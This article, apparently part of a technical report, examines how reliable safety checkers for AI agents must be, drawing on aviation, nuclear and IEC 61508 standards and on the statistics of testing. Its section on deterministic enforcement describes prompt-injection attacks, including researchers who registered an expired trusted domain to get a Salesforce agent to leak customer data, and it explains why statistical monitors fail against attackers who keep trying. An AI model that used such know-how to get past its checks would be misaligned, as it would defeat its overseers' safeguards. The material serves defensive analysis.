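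In the example service, an action has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous before the detector checks it. That chance rises to 8.3% if the detector flags the action and falls to 0.01% if it doesn't. The detector is worth using as a gate only if the blocking threshold lies between 0.01% and 8.3%. The table shows the monthly cost of three policies if each needless block costs $1.

| Policy | Breach costs $5 | Breach costs $1,000 | Breach costs $100,000 |
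|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | $5,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000,000 |
| Block what the detector flags | $10,490 | $109,990 | $10,009,990 |
| Block everything | $999,000 | $999,000 | $999,000 |

At $5 a breach, needless blocks cost more than the breaches the gate prevents. At $1,000, the gate cuts the company's losses by almost 90%, even though it misses one dangerous action in ten. Once a breach costs about 9,900 times as much as a needless block, even the actions the detector has passed are too risky, and the cheapest policy is to block everything. That means closing the service, which would surely cost more than $1 an action.

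A hard limit belongs in the right-hand column or beyond it, since the harm from one breach is very large or too great for money to make up for. Putting the same detector on a more cautious setting reduces misses but adds needless blocks, until no useful work gets done. The company therefore needs a detector that is far better at telling forbidden actions from permitted ones, with few needless blocks and a miss rate near the 8.3 per million demands calculated earlier.

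The cost formula also shows that the requirement is stricter because a single miss does harm that no number of correct decisions can offset. Blocking alone does not make it stricter. Elkan's bank blocks payments automatically and makes many mistakes, but its losses are sums of money that it can budget for and recover through its fees.

### When a signal needs a low error rate too

Signals also need a low false-alarm rate, especially when a person has to review them. The detector in the example service raises 363 flags a day, of which 30 are correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them takes about 30 hours of work a day. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%.

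Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), assumed a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught both but raised a false alarm on one harmless event in a thousand would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds would be real. Even if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions at that lower rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate therefore matters much more than the miss rate for an alarm about rare events.

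Axelsson worried that a security officer who kept finding nothing would learn to ignore alarms, even with time to check them all. He had no experiments on security staff, so he based his estimate of what people tolerate on studies of power stations, mills and ships. According to those studies, most operators have already stopped trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. He also assumed the intrusion figures, though the arithmetic holds for any rare event. Several of the detectors whose published results he compared had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

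*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms. A signal can leave time to wait for more evidence. Suppose that one user in a thousand is an attacker, and that the detector checks each user twice with independent errors. A user flagged once has an 8% chance of being an attacker, and a user flagged twice has an 89% chance. A gate that must allow or block the first action before it runs can't wait for the second check.

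A signal must meet the stricter requirement if a hard limit depends on it alone. If the detector only produces a score and a separate program blocks every action that scores above 0.5, even a flawless program lets through the dangerous actions that score 0.5 or lower. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on guardrails for AI agents, gives a realistic example, a rule that forbids an assistant to email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. Checking the list is simple, but only a fallible judge can decide whether a text contains personal information. The paper's guarantees therefore hold relative to such a judge's verdicts, or as a limit on risk under stated statistical assumptions.

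An enforcement component can be less reliable if the harm is reversible. Suppose a wrongly deleted database costs the company $10,000, or $50 if it can be restored from a backup. If a needless block costs $1, having a backup raises the blocking threshold from 0.01% to 2%, and the detector with the 10% miss rate becomes a reasonable gate. But the backup must then be very reliable. If all 100 breaches a month are deletions and one restoration in a thousand fails, the company still permanently loses 1.2 databases a year on average. A backup also does not help against a leaked password or a payment to a thief who has emptied the account.

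### Must enforcement be deterministic?

People who build and study AI agents disagree about whether a statistical checker should enforce hard limits. The alternative is a deterministic checker, a fixed rule in ordinary code that always gives the same verdict on the same input. For example, a rule that rejects transfers above $50,000 has no random misses, however many transfers it checks.

The case for fixed rules is strongest when someone is deliberately trying to get around them. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or form that an AI system will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack that hides commands in data sent to a database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by keeping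 commands and data separate. A language model doesn't separate them, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and recommends deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, rather than relying on keeping malicious text away from it.

David C is especially wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. A low miss rate on ordinary traffic gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If a classifier missed 1% of attacks at random, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. He also advises operators to log failed calls to other software, since they may reveal an attack that somebody is still refining.

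An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly also argues for checking actions rather than text. An attacker can disguise a malicious instruction in countless ways, but whether an invoice exceeds a limit has a definite answer. In the article's example, a fooled agent tries to approve a $1.2 million invoice, and the gate rejects it regardless of why the agent proposed it. The article rules out using a second language model as the gate, because an attacker could fool that model too.

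Fixed rules have systematic errors rather than random ones. The O'Reilly article describes one such failure at Salesforce, whose AI agents could send data only to domains on a trusted list. One of those domains had expired. Researchers at the company Noma registered it for about five dollars, hid instructions in a web form, and got the agent to send customer data there. The rule worked as written, and it allowed the transfer because the outdated list still included the expired domain.

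Incomplete rules can be harder to notice than wrong ones. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a deployed AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its pass/fail gate checked only for crashes, missing replies and a few other fixed conditions. The gate flagged nothing in 100 test conversations, where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. It therefore had a J of zero, so no correction could recover the true defect rate. The gate failed because nobody had thought of the right rules. An AI judge, which is a statistical checker, noticed much of what the gate missed. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it had noted a suspected bug in 125, but nobody had connected its notes to the gate. This was one company's system, and its developers could have written fixed checks for some of these defects after finding them.

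Axelsson found an early version of this trade-off among intrusion detectors. Some compared activity with the signatures of known attacks, while others flagged anything unusual. The signature detectors came closer to the false-alarm rate he wanted, but in one large test their detection rates fell sharply on new attacks. The anomaly detectors were meant to catch new attacks, but they raised far too many false alarms.

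Some requirements can't be written as rules. Across three sets of test tasks for AI agents, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) judged that fixed rules could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements, often by checking the values in a request. As an illustration, if rules also stopped 74% of the dangerous actions in the example service, they would let through 260 a month, compared with 100 for the detector with the 10% miss rate. If the detector then checked the remaining 260 and still missed 10% of them, 26 would get through. The real number would probably be higher, because actions that are hard to describe in a rule may also be hard for a detector to recognise.

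The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a verdict can be deterministic and still be wrong about the world. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe a care robot with a fixed rule about which rooms it may enter and when. The rule gives a yes or no, but it relies on the robot's sensors, which can misread a room. Bensalem and colleagues prefer yes/no guarantees where they are achievable, but argue that a whole system built around a language model can only have a probability of being safe.

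The case for fixed code is convincing when the rule is easy to write and the data come from a reliable record, as with a spending cap or a revoked permission. A statistical checker would add random misses there and bring little benefit. But no list of conditions captures whether an email is a fraud attempt. The O'Reilly article proposes leaving such decisions to the model and limiting the damage with reversible actions and human review. David C advises that the task may not be a good use for a language model if these measures still leave more risk than the system can tolerate.

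## How aviation, nuclear and industrial standards set acceptable failure probabilities

The requirement is 8.3 misses per million demands because the company decided to accept one breach in ten years. The arithmetic does not justify choosing ten years rather than one or a thousand. Aircraft makers, reactor operators and chemical companies face the same choice and must defend it to a regulator. They start from the harm a failure would do and the risks people already accept, then derive an acceptable failure probability for a single device.

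### Aviation's one in a billion

A failure condition is a dangerous state of an aircraft caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud. US rules require any failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". Engineers take that to mean an average probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the figure goes back to Britain's certification of Concorde.

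In the 1960s, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them, so it wanted fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, which proved impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

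10⁻⁶ accidents per hour × 10% ÷ 100 conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

This splits a risk budget evenly across the failure conditions. By the union bound, the total stays within one per 10 million hours even if the conditions are related, as long as there are no more than 100 of them.

Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, gives a different starting point. He puts the 1970s accident rate at about four per million hours, and the rate of system-related accidents at four per 10 million hours. Regulators set the target at one per 10 million hours to improve safety. Dividing this by the same 100 conditions gives the same figure. The two accounts disagree about whether the target preserved the existing level of safety or demanded a fourfold improvement.

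The 10⁻⁹ limit comes from rounded estimates and a policy choice. The FAA can accept a calculated probability of up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, because data on component failures are seldom precise. It has kept the figure because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have been acceptably safe in service. It also warns that the figure is not a target accident rate, and that meeting it in a calculation is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

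### More severe failures must be rarer

The FAA sorts failure conditions by their effects and sets a different probability limit for each class, except that failures with no effect on safety have no limit. The table shows the other four classes. Its last two columns apply the limits to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that fly 60,000 hours each, or 60 million hours in all.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Expected occurrences per aircraft | Expected occurrences in the fleet |
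|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 60 | 60,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 | 600 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 0.006 | 6 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 0.00006 | 0.06 |

The counts agree with the FAA's verbal descriptions. The FAA says a hazardous condition may occur "a few times" in the life of all aircraft of a type, and the count here is six. It does not expect a catastrophic condition to occur at all in that time, and a particular one has a 6% chance of occurring in this fleet.

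The agreement is weaker for a larger fleet. Five thousand aircraft with the same flying hours per aircraft would have a 26% chance of experiencing a particular catastrophic condition. The limit also applies to each condition separately. If the type had 100 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, the smaller fleet could expect six catastrophes. Many conditions are probably far below the limit, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that a popular type will never crash because of a system failure.

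An average over all flight hours could also hide a dangerous few minutes. If a failure matters only during the last five minutes of a four-hour flight, spreading its risk over the whole flight would make it look 48 times smaller. The FAA therefore requires the probability of such a failure to meet the limit under the conditions in which it matters.

For equipment that protects against an outside event, the FAA combines the chance of the event with the chance that the protection fails, as in the formula for expected breaches. If a cargo fire broke out once in 10 million flight hours, a fire-suppression system that failed in one fire out of 100 would make the combined probability 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Whether that system is reliable enough therefore depends on how rare fires are.

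### No single failure may be catastrophic

The FAA tells designers to assume that any single component or connection may fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure the aircraft would survive. A design in which one broken part can destroy the aircraft is therefore unacceptable, even if the calculated probability of that failure is very low.

Under the rule, the manufacturer doesn't have to claim that a part almost never breaks. Suppose that two independent channels each fail in one flight hour out of 100,000. The probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, well below the limit. Engineers can check a rate of one in 100,000 against experience far more easily than a rate of one in a billion.

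The calculation is valid only if the two channels fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several components fail for one shared reason. If a shared power supply disabled both channels once in 10 million hours, this would be a thousand times more likely than two separate failures coinciding, and a hundred times more frequent than the limit allows. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The possible shared causes it lists include local fires, a sensor that feeds several systems, and errors in requirements or maintenance. It asks for special attention to causes that could disable both a system and its safeguard.

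A backup can also fail unnoticed long before it is needed. The FAA wants designers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical and to limit how long the others can go undetected. One way to comply is to multiply the failure rate by the longest time a failure can stay hidden, and keep the result at or below 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

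The rule has a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable person would agree won't happen. The manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to claim this exception.

Aviation's numerical limits apply mainly to random hardware failures. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error. Testing cannot find every mistake in complex software, so the FAA relies on a disciplined development process instead. The worse the possible effect of a mistake, the more thoroughly the manufacturer must check the requirements, design and code.

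### Britain's three regions of nuclear risk

British nuclear regulation starts from a person's yearly risk of death. Risk above an upper level is unacceptable, risk below a lower level is broadly acceptable, and risk between the two is tolerable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses the country's nuclear sites, gives the figures in the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

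| What the figure measures, per year | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's risk of death, from all sources | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| A member of the public's risk of death, from all sources | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| One person's risk of death from radiation in an accident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance of an accident that causes 100 or more deaths from radiation | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

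The first two lines come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), and ONR uses the other two to judge nuclear accidents. ONR's existing guidance has the same accident figures. The last line counts accidents at a site rather than the risk to one person, and its levels are ten times stricter because such an accident could affect a whole region or country.

These figures measure risk to people, not the failure rate of a device, and they allow for every safeguard, the weather and where people live. The person in the calculation is often hypothetical, such as someone who lives on the site boundary. Comparing these levels with aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour therefore requires a conversion. If a passenger flies 100 hours a year on airliners that just meet the overall target of one system-related accident per 10 million hours, and nobody survives such accidents, the passenger's yearly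 risk of dying in one is 1 in 100,000. Under the British scheme, that risk would be tolerable but ten times too high to be broadly acceptable.

ONR defines tolerability as "a willingness to live with a risk in order to secure certain benefits", with confidence that somebody is controlling the risk properly. Most nuclear activities fall into the tolerable region, where the main question is whether the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

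Suppose a new barrier would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 100 workers from 5 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, and would last 20 years. It would prevent 0.08 deaths on average, a benefit of £160,000 if the operator valued a prevented death at £2 million. A price of £300,000 exceeds the benefit but might not be grossly disproportionate to it, in which case the operator would have to buy the barrier. A price of £5 million probably would be grossly disproportionate. ONR does not always ask for this calculation. It first asks whether the operator has followed established good practice, and then whether going further is reasonable.

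The levels are policy for inspectors and do not bind operators, apart from the legal limits on radiation doses. Operators have a legal duty to reduce risk in all three regions. Even when a plant's risk is broadly acceptable, its operator must still make cheap improvements, although ONR will seldom spend time looking for them. Under the ONR draft, a plant with an unacceptable risk may keep running only if nothing practicable would reduce the risk in the short term, and inspectors should then ask for a plan to reduce it as soon as possible.

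Like the FAA, ONR restricts averaging. If repairing an old plant involves a few weeks of riskier work, the operator can't justify that work solely by spreading the extra risk over a year or by noting that the work is brief. The operator also needs safeguards for the work itself.

ONR (2026) plans to replace its "numerical targets" with "risk indicators", without changing the accident figures. It would also rename the lower level from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level". The new name fits the level's function, which is to mark where inspectors can stop looking for improvements. The consultation on the draft was due to close on September 18, and the final version was expected in December, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

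People also disagree about who should set the acceptable levels of risk. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, criticised an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" and recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. How much risk a country tolerates is a political choice as much as a technical one, because the risk and the electricity go to different people.

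### The two tables of IEC 61508

Chemical plants, refineries and machine builders need a way to get from a tolerable risk to a specification for a device. For this purpose, IEC 61508 provides four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The standard has a separate table for each way of using a protective function, combined here:

| Level | Function that rarely has to act: probability of failure on demand | Function that acts often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
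|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The first column applies when demands come no more than once a year, and the second when they come more often or the function controls the hazard all the time.

The division follows from how equipment breaks. For example, a pressure switch might develop a dangerous fault once in 2 million hours, and a technician might test it once a year. If the switch hardly ever has to act, a fault usually stays hidden until the next test, for half a year on average. The chance that the switch is already broken at any moment, called its probability of failure on demand, is therefore about 4,380 hours ÷ 2 million hours, or 0.2%. If the switch has to act every day, the first demand after a fault leads to harm, long before the yearly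 test. Harm then occurs about as often as faults do, so the failure rate per hour is the useful figure.

The columns are equivalent at roughly one demand a year. At that rate, a function that fails on one demand in ten fails to prevent harm once in ten years. A year has nearly 10⁴ hours, so this is about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour.

To choose a level, a company compares how often the danger arises with how often it can tolerate the harm. Suppose the pressure in a vessel would rise too far once in 5 years, and the company will accept one burst in 10,000 years. If a trip is the only safeguard, it may fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3. If the vessel also has an independent relief valve that fails on 1 demand in 100, only one pressure rise in 500 years gets past the valve. The trip may then fail on at most 1 demand in 20, which is SIL 1.

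IEC 61508 leaves companies and their regulators to set the tolerable frequency. British companies widely use the boundaries in the Health and Safety Executive's 2001 document, but they apply them in very different ways. A poorly chosen tolerable frequency leads to the wrong safety integrity level (SIL), however careful the later calculation is.

To qualify for a level, a device must have a low enough failure rate and also be specified, designed and tested by the methods the standard prescribes, which get stricter at higher levels. Like the FAA's rules on software, these methods are meant to prevent systematic errors, which a calculation of hardware failures leaves out.

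### Why control and protection are separate

A plant's ordinary control system keeps pressures, temperatures and levels within their normal range. The protective system does nothing until one of them crosses a safety limit, and then shuts the plant down. Engineers try to give the two systems separate sensors, computers and valves, because a failure of the control system is a common reason the protective system is needed.

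For example, a level sensor may stick at half full, so the controller keeps filling the tank. A safety trip with its own sensor will still stop the flow. But if the trip relies on the same sensor, it won't act, so a single fault both creates the danger and disables the safeguard.

Standards also limit how reliable a company may assume its control system to be. Under IEC 61508, a company may not assume that dangerous failures occur less often than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years) unless it develops the system to the standard's safety requirements. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, lets a company count an ordinary control system as a safeguard in some cases, but only if it assumes that the system reduces risk by no more than a factor of ten. Control systems are complicated and staff adjust them often, and each adjustment can introduce a fault that nobody has analysed.

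Separating the trip from the control system can make accidents much rarer. If the control system fails once in eleven years and a separate trip fails on one demand in 100, an accident happens about once in 1,100 years. But if one in five control failures comes from a sensor that the trip also relies on, the trip fails too in those cases, and an accident happens about once in 55 years. A better trip would hardly help, because the shared sensor causes almost all the accidents.

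Nuclear regulators apply the same principle to a longer series of safeguards. The ONR draft lists five levels of defence, from sound design to emergency response. Control systems and alarms belong to the second level and protective measures to the third. The levels should be independent where possible, so that if one fails, the next can make up for it.

In the example service, the agents correspond to the control system and the checker to the protective system. If both run on the same language model, the checker may misjudge a command for the same reason that the agent proposed it. Its miss rate could then be much higher on the agents' mistakes than on a general test set. A fixed spending cap in the payment system does not have this weakness.

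### The example service in both tables

One breach in ten years is one in 87,600 hours, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is slightly less strict than SIL 1, the lowest level in the hourly column. The same target allows 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per demand, which is stricter than SIL 4, the highest level in the per-demand column.

Both figures describe the same checker. The service faces 1,000 demands a month, or about 1.37 an hour, so 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per demand equals 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. The figures contradict each other only if someone applies the per-demand column to a system with thousands of demands a year, because that column's levels assume at most one. At one demand a year, a function at the weaker edge of SIL 4 would let harm through once in 10,000 years. In the example service, with 12,000 demands a year, the same function would let harm through about every ten months.

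The hourly column of IEC 61508 would apply, since demands come far more often than once a year. The required level is low because the company's target is lenient. If a breach could kill someone and the company accepted one breach in 10,000 years, the maximum failure rate would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or SIL 3, and the checker could miss only 8.3 demands in a billion.

Even the lenient target is hard to meet, because the checker must stop all but one of 120,000 dangerous actions. The hourly figure suits equipment that works correctly on every demand until it breaks. But a classifier can misjudge a command without being broken, so a certificate for the server it runs on would provide little evidence of how often it misses dangerous commands.

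Crashes of the checker need a separate limit. If the checker crashed and let every action through for a day before anyone noticed, about 33 dangerous actions would run. To average one breach in ten years from such crashes alone, the company could allow one crash in about 330 years, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is SIL 2. Making the service stop whenever the checker crashes would be much easier than meeting that limit.

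If only one action in 12 million were dangerous, the service would face one demand a year and the two columns would match. The checker could then miss one demand in ten, the upper limit for SIL 1, and the company would expect only one breach in ten years.

### A miss rate for a neural network

Aviation software normally gets no numerical failure target. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) expects regulators to require one for machine-learning components, and derives one for an emergency braking system that helps pilots on the ground. A camera films the route ahead, a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs, and the system alerts the crew if they approach a restricted area.

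The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing or false alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment divided the allowed failure probability among the parts of the system and gave missed signs a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. It halved this share because there are two signs per flight on average. The network and the software that processes its output may therefore fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or 1 in 5,000.

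The network gets 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six, so an alert fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If misses were independent, a network that missed the sign in 12.4% of images would just meet the target. Pai sets the maximum miss rate at 10% to leave a margin, and at that rate the chance of seven or more misses would be about 1 in 20,000.

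The number of detections required is a design choice. The network could miss 17.7% of images if five detections out of 12 are required, but only 8.7% if seven are. Requiring fewer detections would also make false alerts easier to trigger. Pai leaves false alerts for later work and acknowledges that the present requirements are too optimistic because they omit them.

A component that is wrong about one image in ten can thus belong to a system that misses at most one sign in 5,000. The improvement comes entirely from combining images, and the images are not independent. Successive frames show the same sign in nearly the same light, and the same network processes them all. Suppose the network missed every frame in 10% of approaches, perhaps because of glare, and none in the others. It would still meet the 10% requirement per image, but the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times more often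 than the target allows.

Pai acknowledges the dependence, but says that the independent model serves only to set the requirements and that engineers must verify the system on realistic, correlated images. This works only if they test the final target of 1 in 5,000 on whole approaches, because the network in the glare example would pass a test on single images. Pai's claim that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction" therefore holds for the independent model, but not for every network that satisfies the requirements.

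The method would be even riskier for a stricter target. If the failure were classed as hazardous instead of minor, the limit would be 10,000 times lower. Yet with the same division of the budget and the same 12 images, the independent model would still permit the network to miss about 3% of images. The requirement changes so little because it depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Pai's example does not include a hazardous failure. It covers the alert to pilots who are already watching and leaves out automatic braking.

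### Capability thresholds in frontier AI

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, mostly use capability thresholds in their safety policies. When a model can do something specified in the policy, such as give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds named "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". Such policies rarely state how often a safeguard may fail or what yearly probability of a catastrophe the company accepts.

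The thresholds classify severity, as the FAA's table does, but don't give an acceptable probability for each level. A developer can therefore say that its safeguards are adequate without committing to a miss rate that an outsider could check. If the policy gave a tolerable number of breaches a year, engineers could divide it among monitoring, access controls and classifiers, as Pai divides the braking system's target. They could also work out when growing traffic had made an old classifier inadequate, even if the model's capabilities hadn't changed.

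Supporters of numerical targets can also point to how aviation adopted them. Vincent describes the automatic landing systems of the early 1960s as much more complex than earlier equipment and "not obviously safe". Regulators responded by setting numerical objectives, without waiting for decades of experience with those systems, and left designers to show how they would meet them.

However, aviation regulators knew roughly how often airliners crashed and what share of crashes involved aircraft systems, and they could estimate the number of catastrophic failure conditions. Nobody has comparable figures for the worst outcomes of frontier AI. There is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate a starting rate, and no short list of the ways a model that can write and run programs could fail. If a developer set a target of 10⁻⁹, the number would be little more than a guess.

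Attackers make the problem harder. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events in its analysis, but misuse is one of the main dangers of a frontier model. Unlike a valve's wear rate, a classifier's miss rate can rise within hours once people share a way around it. Any stated probability would therefore have to include a forecast of what attackers will try. Since most of a classifier's errors are also systematic, faithfully copying aviation would mean treating the classifier like software, by requiring disciplined development and not assigning a failure rate.

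British nuclear policy offers some support for capability thresholds. Where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, the ONR draft allows inspectors to focus on the hazard itself. A capability threshold is similar because it triggers precautions based on what a model could do, before anyone can estimate how likely the harm is. But ONR sets the levels and checks the operator's reasoning, whereas AI developers largely choose their own thresholds.

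Numerical limits are easiest to justify for frequent, countable harms. The company running the example service sees 1,000 dangerous actions a month, so it can set a yearly limit on breaches, estimate its checker's miss rate and revise either when the evidence changes. A precise probability would add little for a catastrophe that has never happened. The older industries' rules about single failures and separate protection are still useful in that case, because a developer can check whether one classifier is the only barrier to a catastrophe without estimating how often it fails.

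## What testing and redundancy can establish about very small failure rates

A company that sets a limit on its checker's miss rate also has to show that the checker stays within the limit. The direct way is to give the checker dangerous cases and count the misses. If the limit is very low, the tester hopes to see no misses, and a perfect score is stronger evidence when the test includes more cases.

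### The rule of three

If errors are independent, a checker with miss rate p catches n dangerous cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit on p at 95% confidence, the tester finds the value at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n trials, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. If a checker catches 300 dangerous cases out of 300, for example, the tester can claim a miss rate of no more than 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, gives the example of 4,602 demands without a failure, which support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 demands.

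| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1 miss in 100 demands | 300 demands |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 demands |
| At most 8.3 in a million (example service) | 360,000 demands, or 30 years of the service's traffic |
| At most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour (aviation's limit) | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from an annex to IEC 61508 that follows the same arithmetic. For SIL 4 at 95% confidence, the table lists 300,000 failure-free demands or 3 billion failure-free hours.

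Even a good checker would probably fail a test of this size. If the example service's checker missed exactly 8.3 dangerous actions in a million, it would average three misses in 360,000 cases and have only a 5% chance of missing none. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to miss only about 1 in 3.4 million, a rate 28 times lower than the target. A test that allows one miss needs about 570,000 cases to support the same claim.

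The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use. Bishop and colleagues require that each case be as likely to appear in the test as in operation, and that the tester recognise every failure. Suppose that 1% of dangerous actions are scripts in a language the checker can't read. If the test contains no such scripts, the checker could score perfectly on 360,000 cases and still miss 1% of dangerous actions in use.

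The company would also have trouble finding the cases. It can't collect them from the actions its checker has blocked, because that would leave out every miss. Reviewers reading random traffic would have to go through 360 million actions to find 360,000 dangerous ones. Anthropic had 52 real dangerous actions for testing its classifier, and even catching all of them would support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 6%.

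### What a long run without failures predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how long a program that has not failed so far is likely to continue without failing. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as an observer's degree of belief and updates it with evidence. Their observer starts out ignorant, giving every failure rate equal weight. A program with λ failures per hour survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so a clean run of t₀ hours reduces the weight of each rate by that factor. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over these weights gives:

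chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, the chance of another 10,000 is 9%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%. In the example service, a first year without a breach would give a 50% chance of a second such year and a 9% chance of ten more such years.

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, but this knowledge gives only limited help in showing that failures are very rare. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that should have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but that its developers can test for only a thousand hours. In one of their examples, the observer must believe before the test that the program has a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. A thousand hours without failure then raises this to 50%, so nearly all the confidence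 comes from the prior belief.

Butler and Finelli (1991) of NASA reached the same conclusion with classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

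### Debugging, good practice and proof

Developers normally fix the faults they find, so a program becomes more reliable during testing, but the improvement slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control system, twelve times as much testing increased the mean time to failure less than fourfold. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

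Butler and Finelli extrapolated the reliability improvement of six programs to a rate of one failure in a billion hours. They assumed that each program handled only one input a minute in normal operation and that tests ran 1,000 times faster. Finding the last fault that had to be removed to reach that rate would still have taken between 19 and 66 years, depending on the program.

A developer's record also counts as evidence. If a method has produced ten ultra-reliable programs out of ten, an observer with no other information should still, by Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, expect a 1 in 12 chance that the next one falls short. Few methods have a record that good. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the proof may contain a mistake, or the specification may not match the world. Littlewood and Strigini expected all this evidence combined to support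 slightly stronger claims, but not claims stronger by several orders of magnitude.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues, who study autonomous vehicles, say that how to combine test evidence remains an open question. Testers often concentrate on high-risk driving scenarios to save time. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that they still lack a sound basis for deciding when to stop testing and estimating how much risk remains.

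Some engineers reject failure rates for software because its faults are systematic. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it can run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each provides no evidence about the second hour, and that changing the program generally restarts the count of failure-free hours. For an AI checker, such changes would include every model update.

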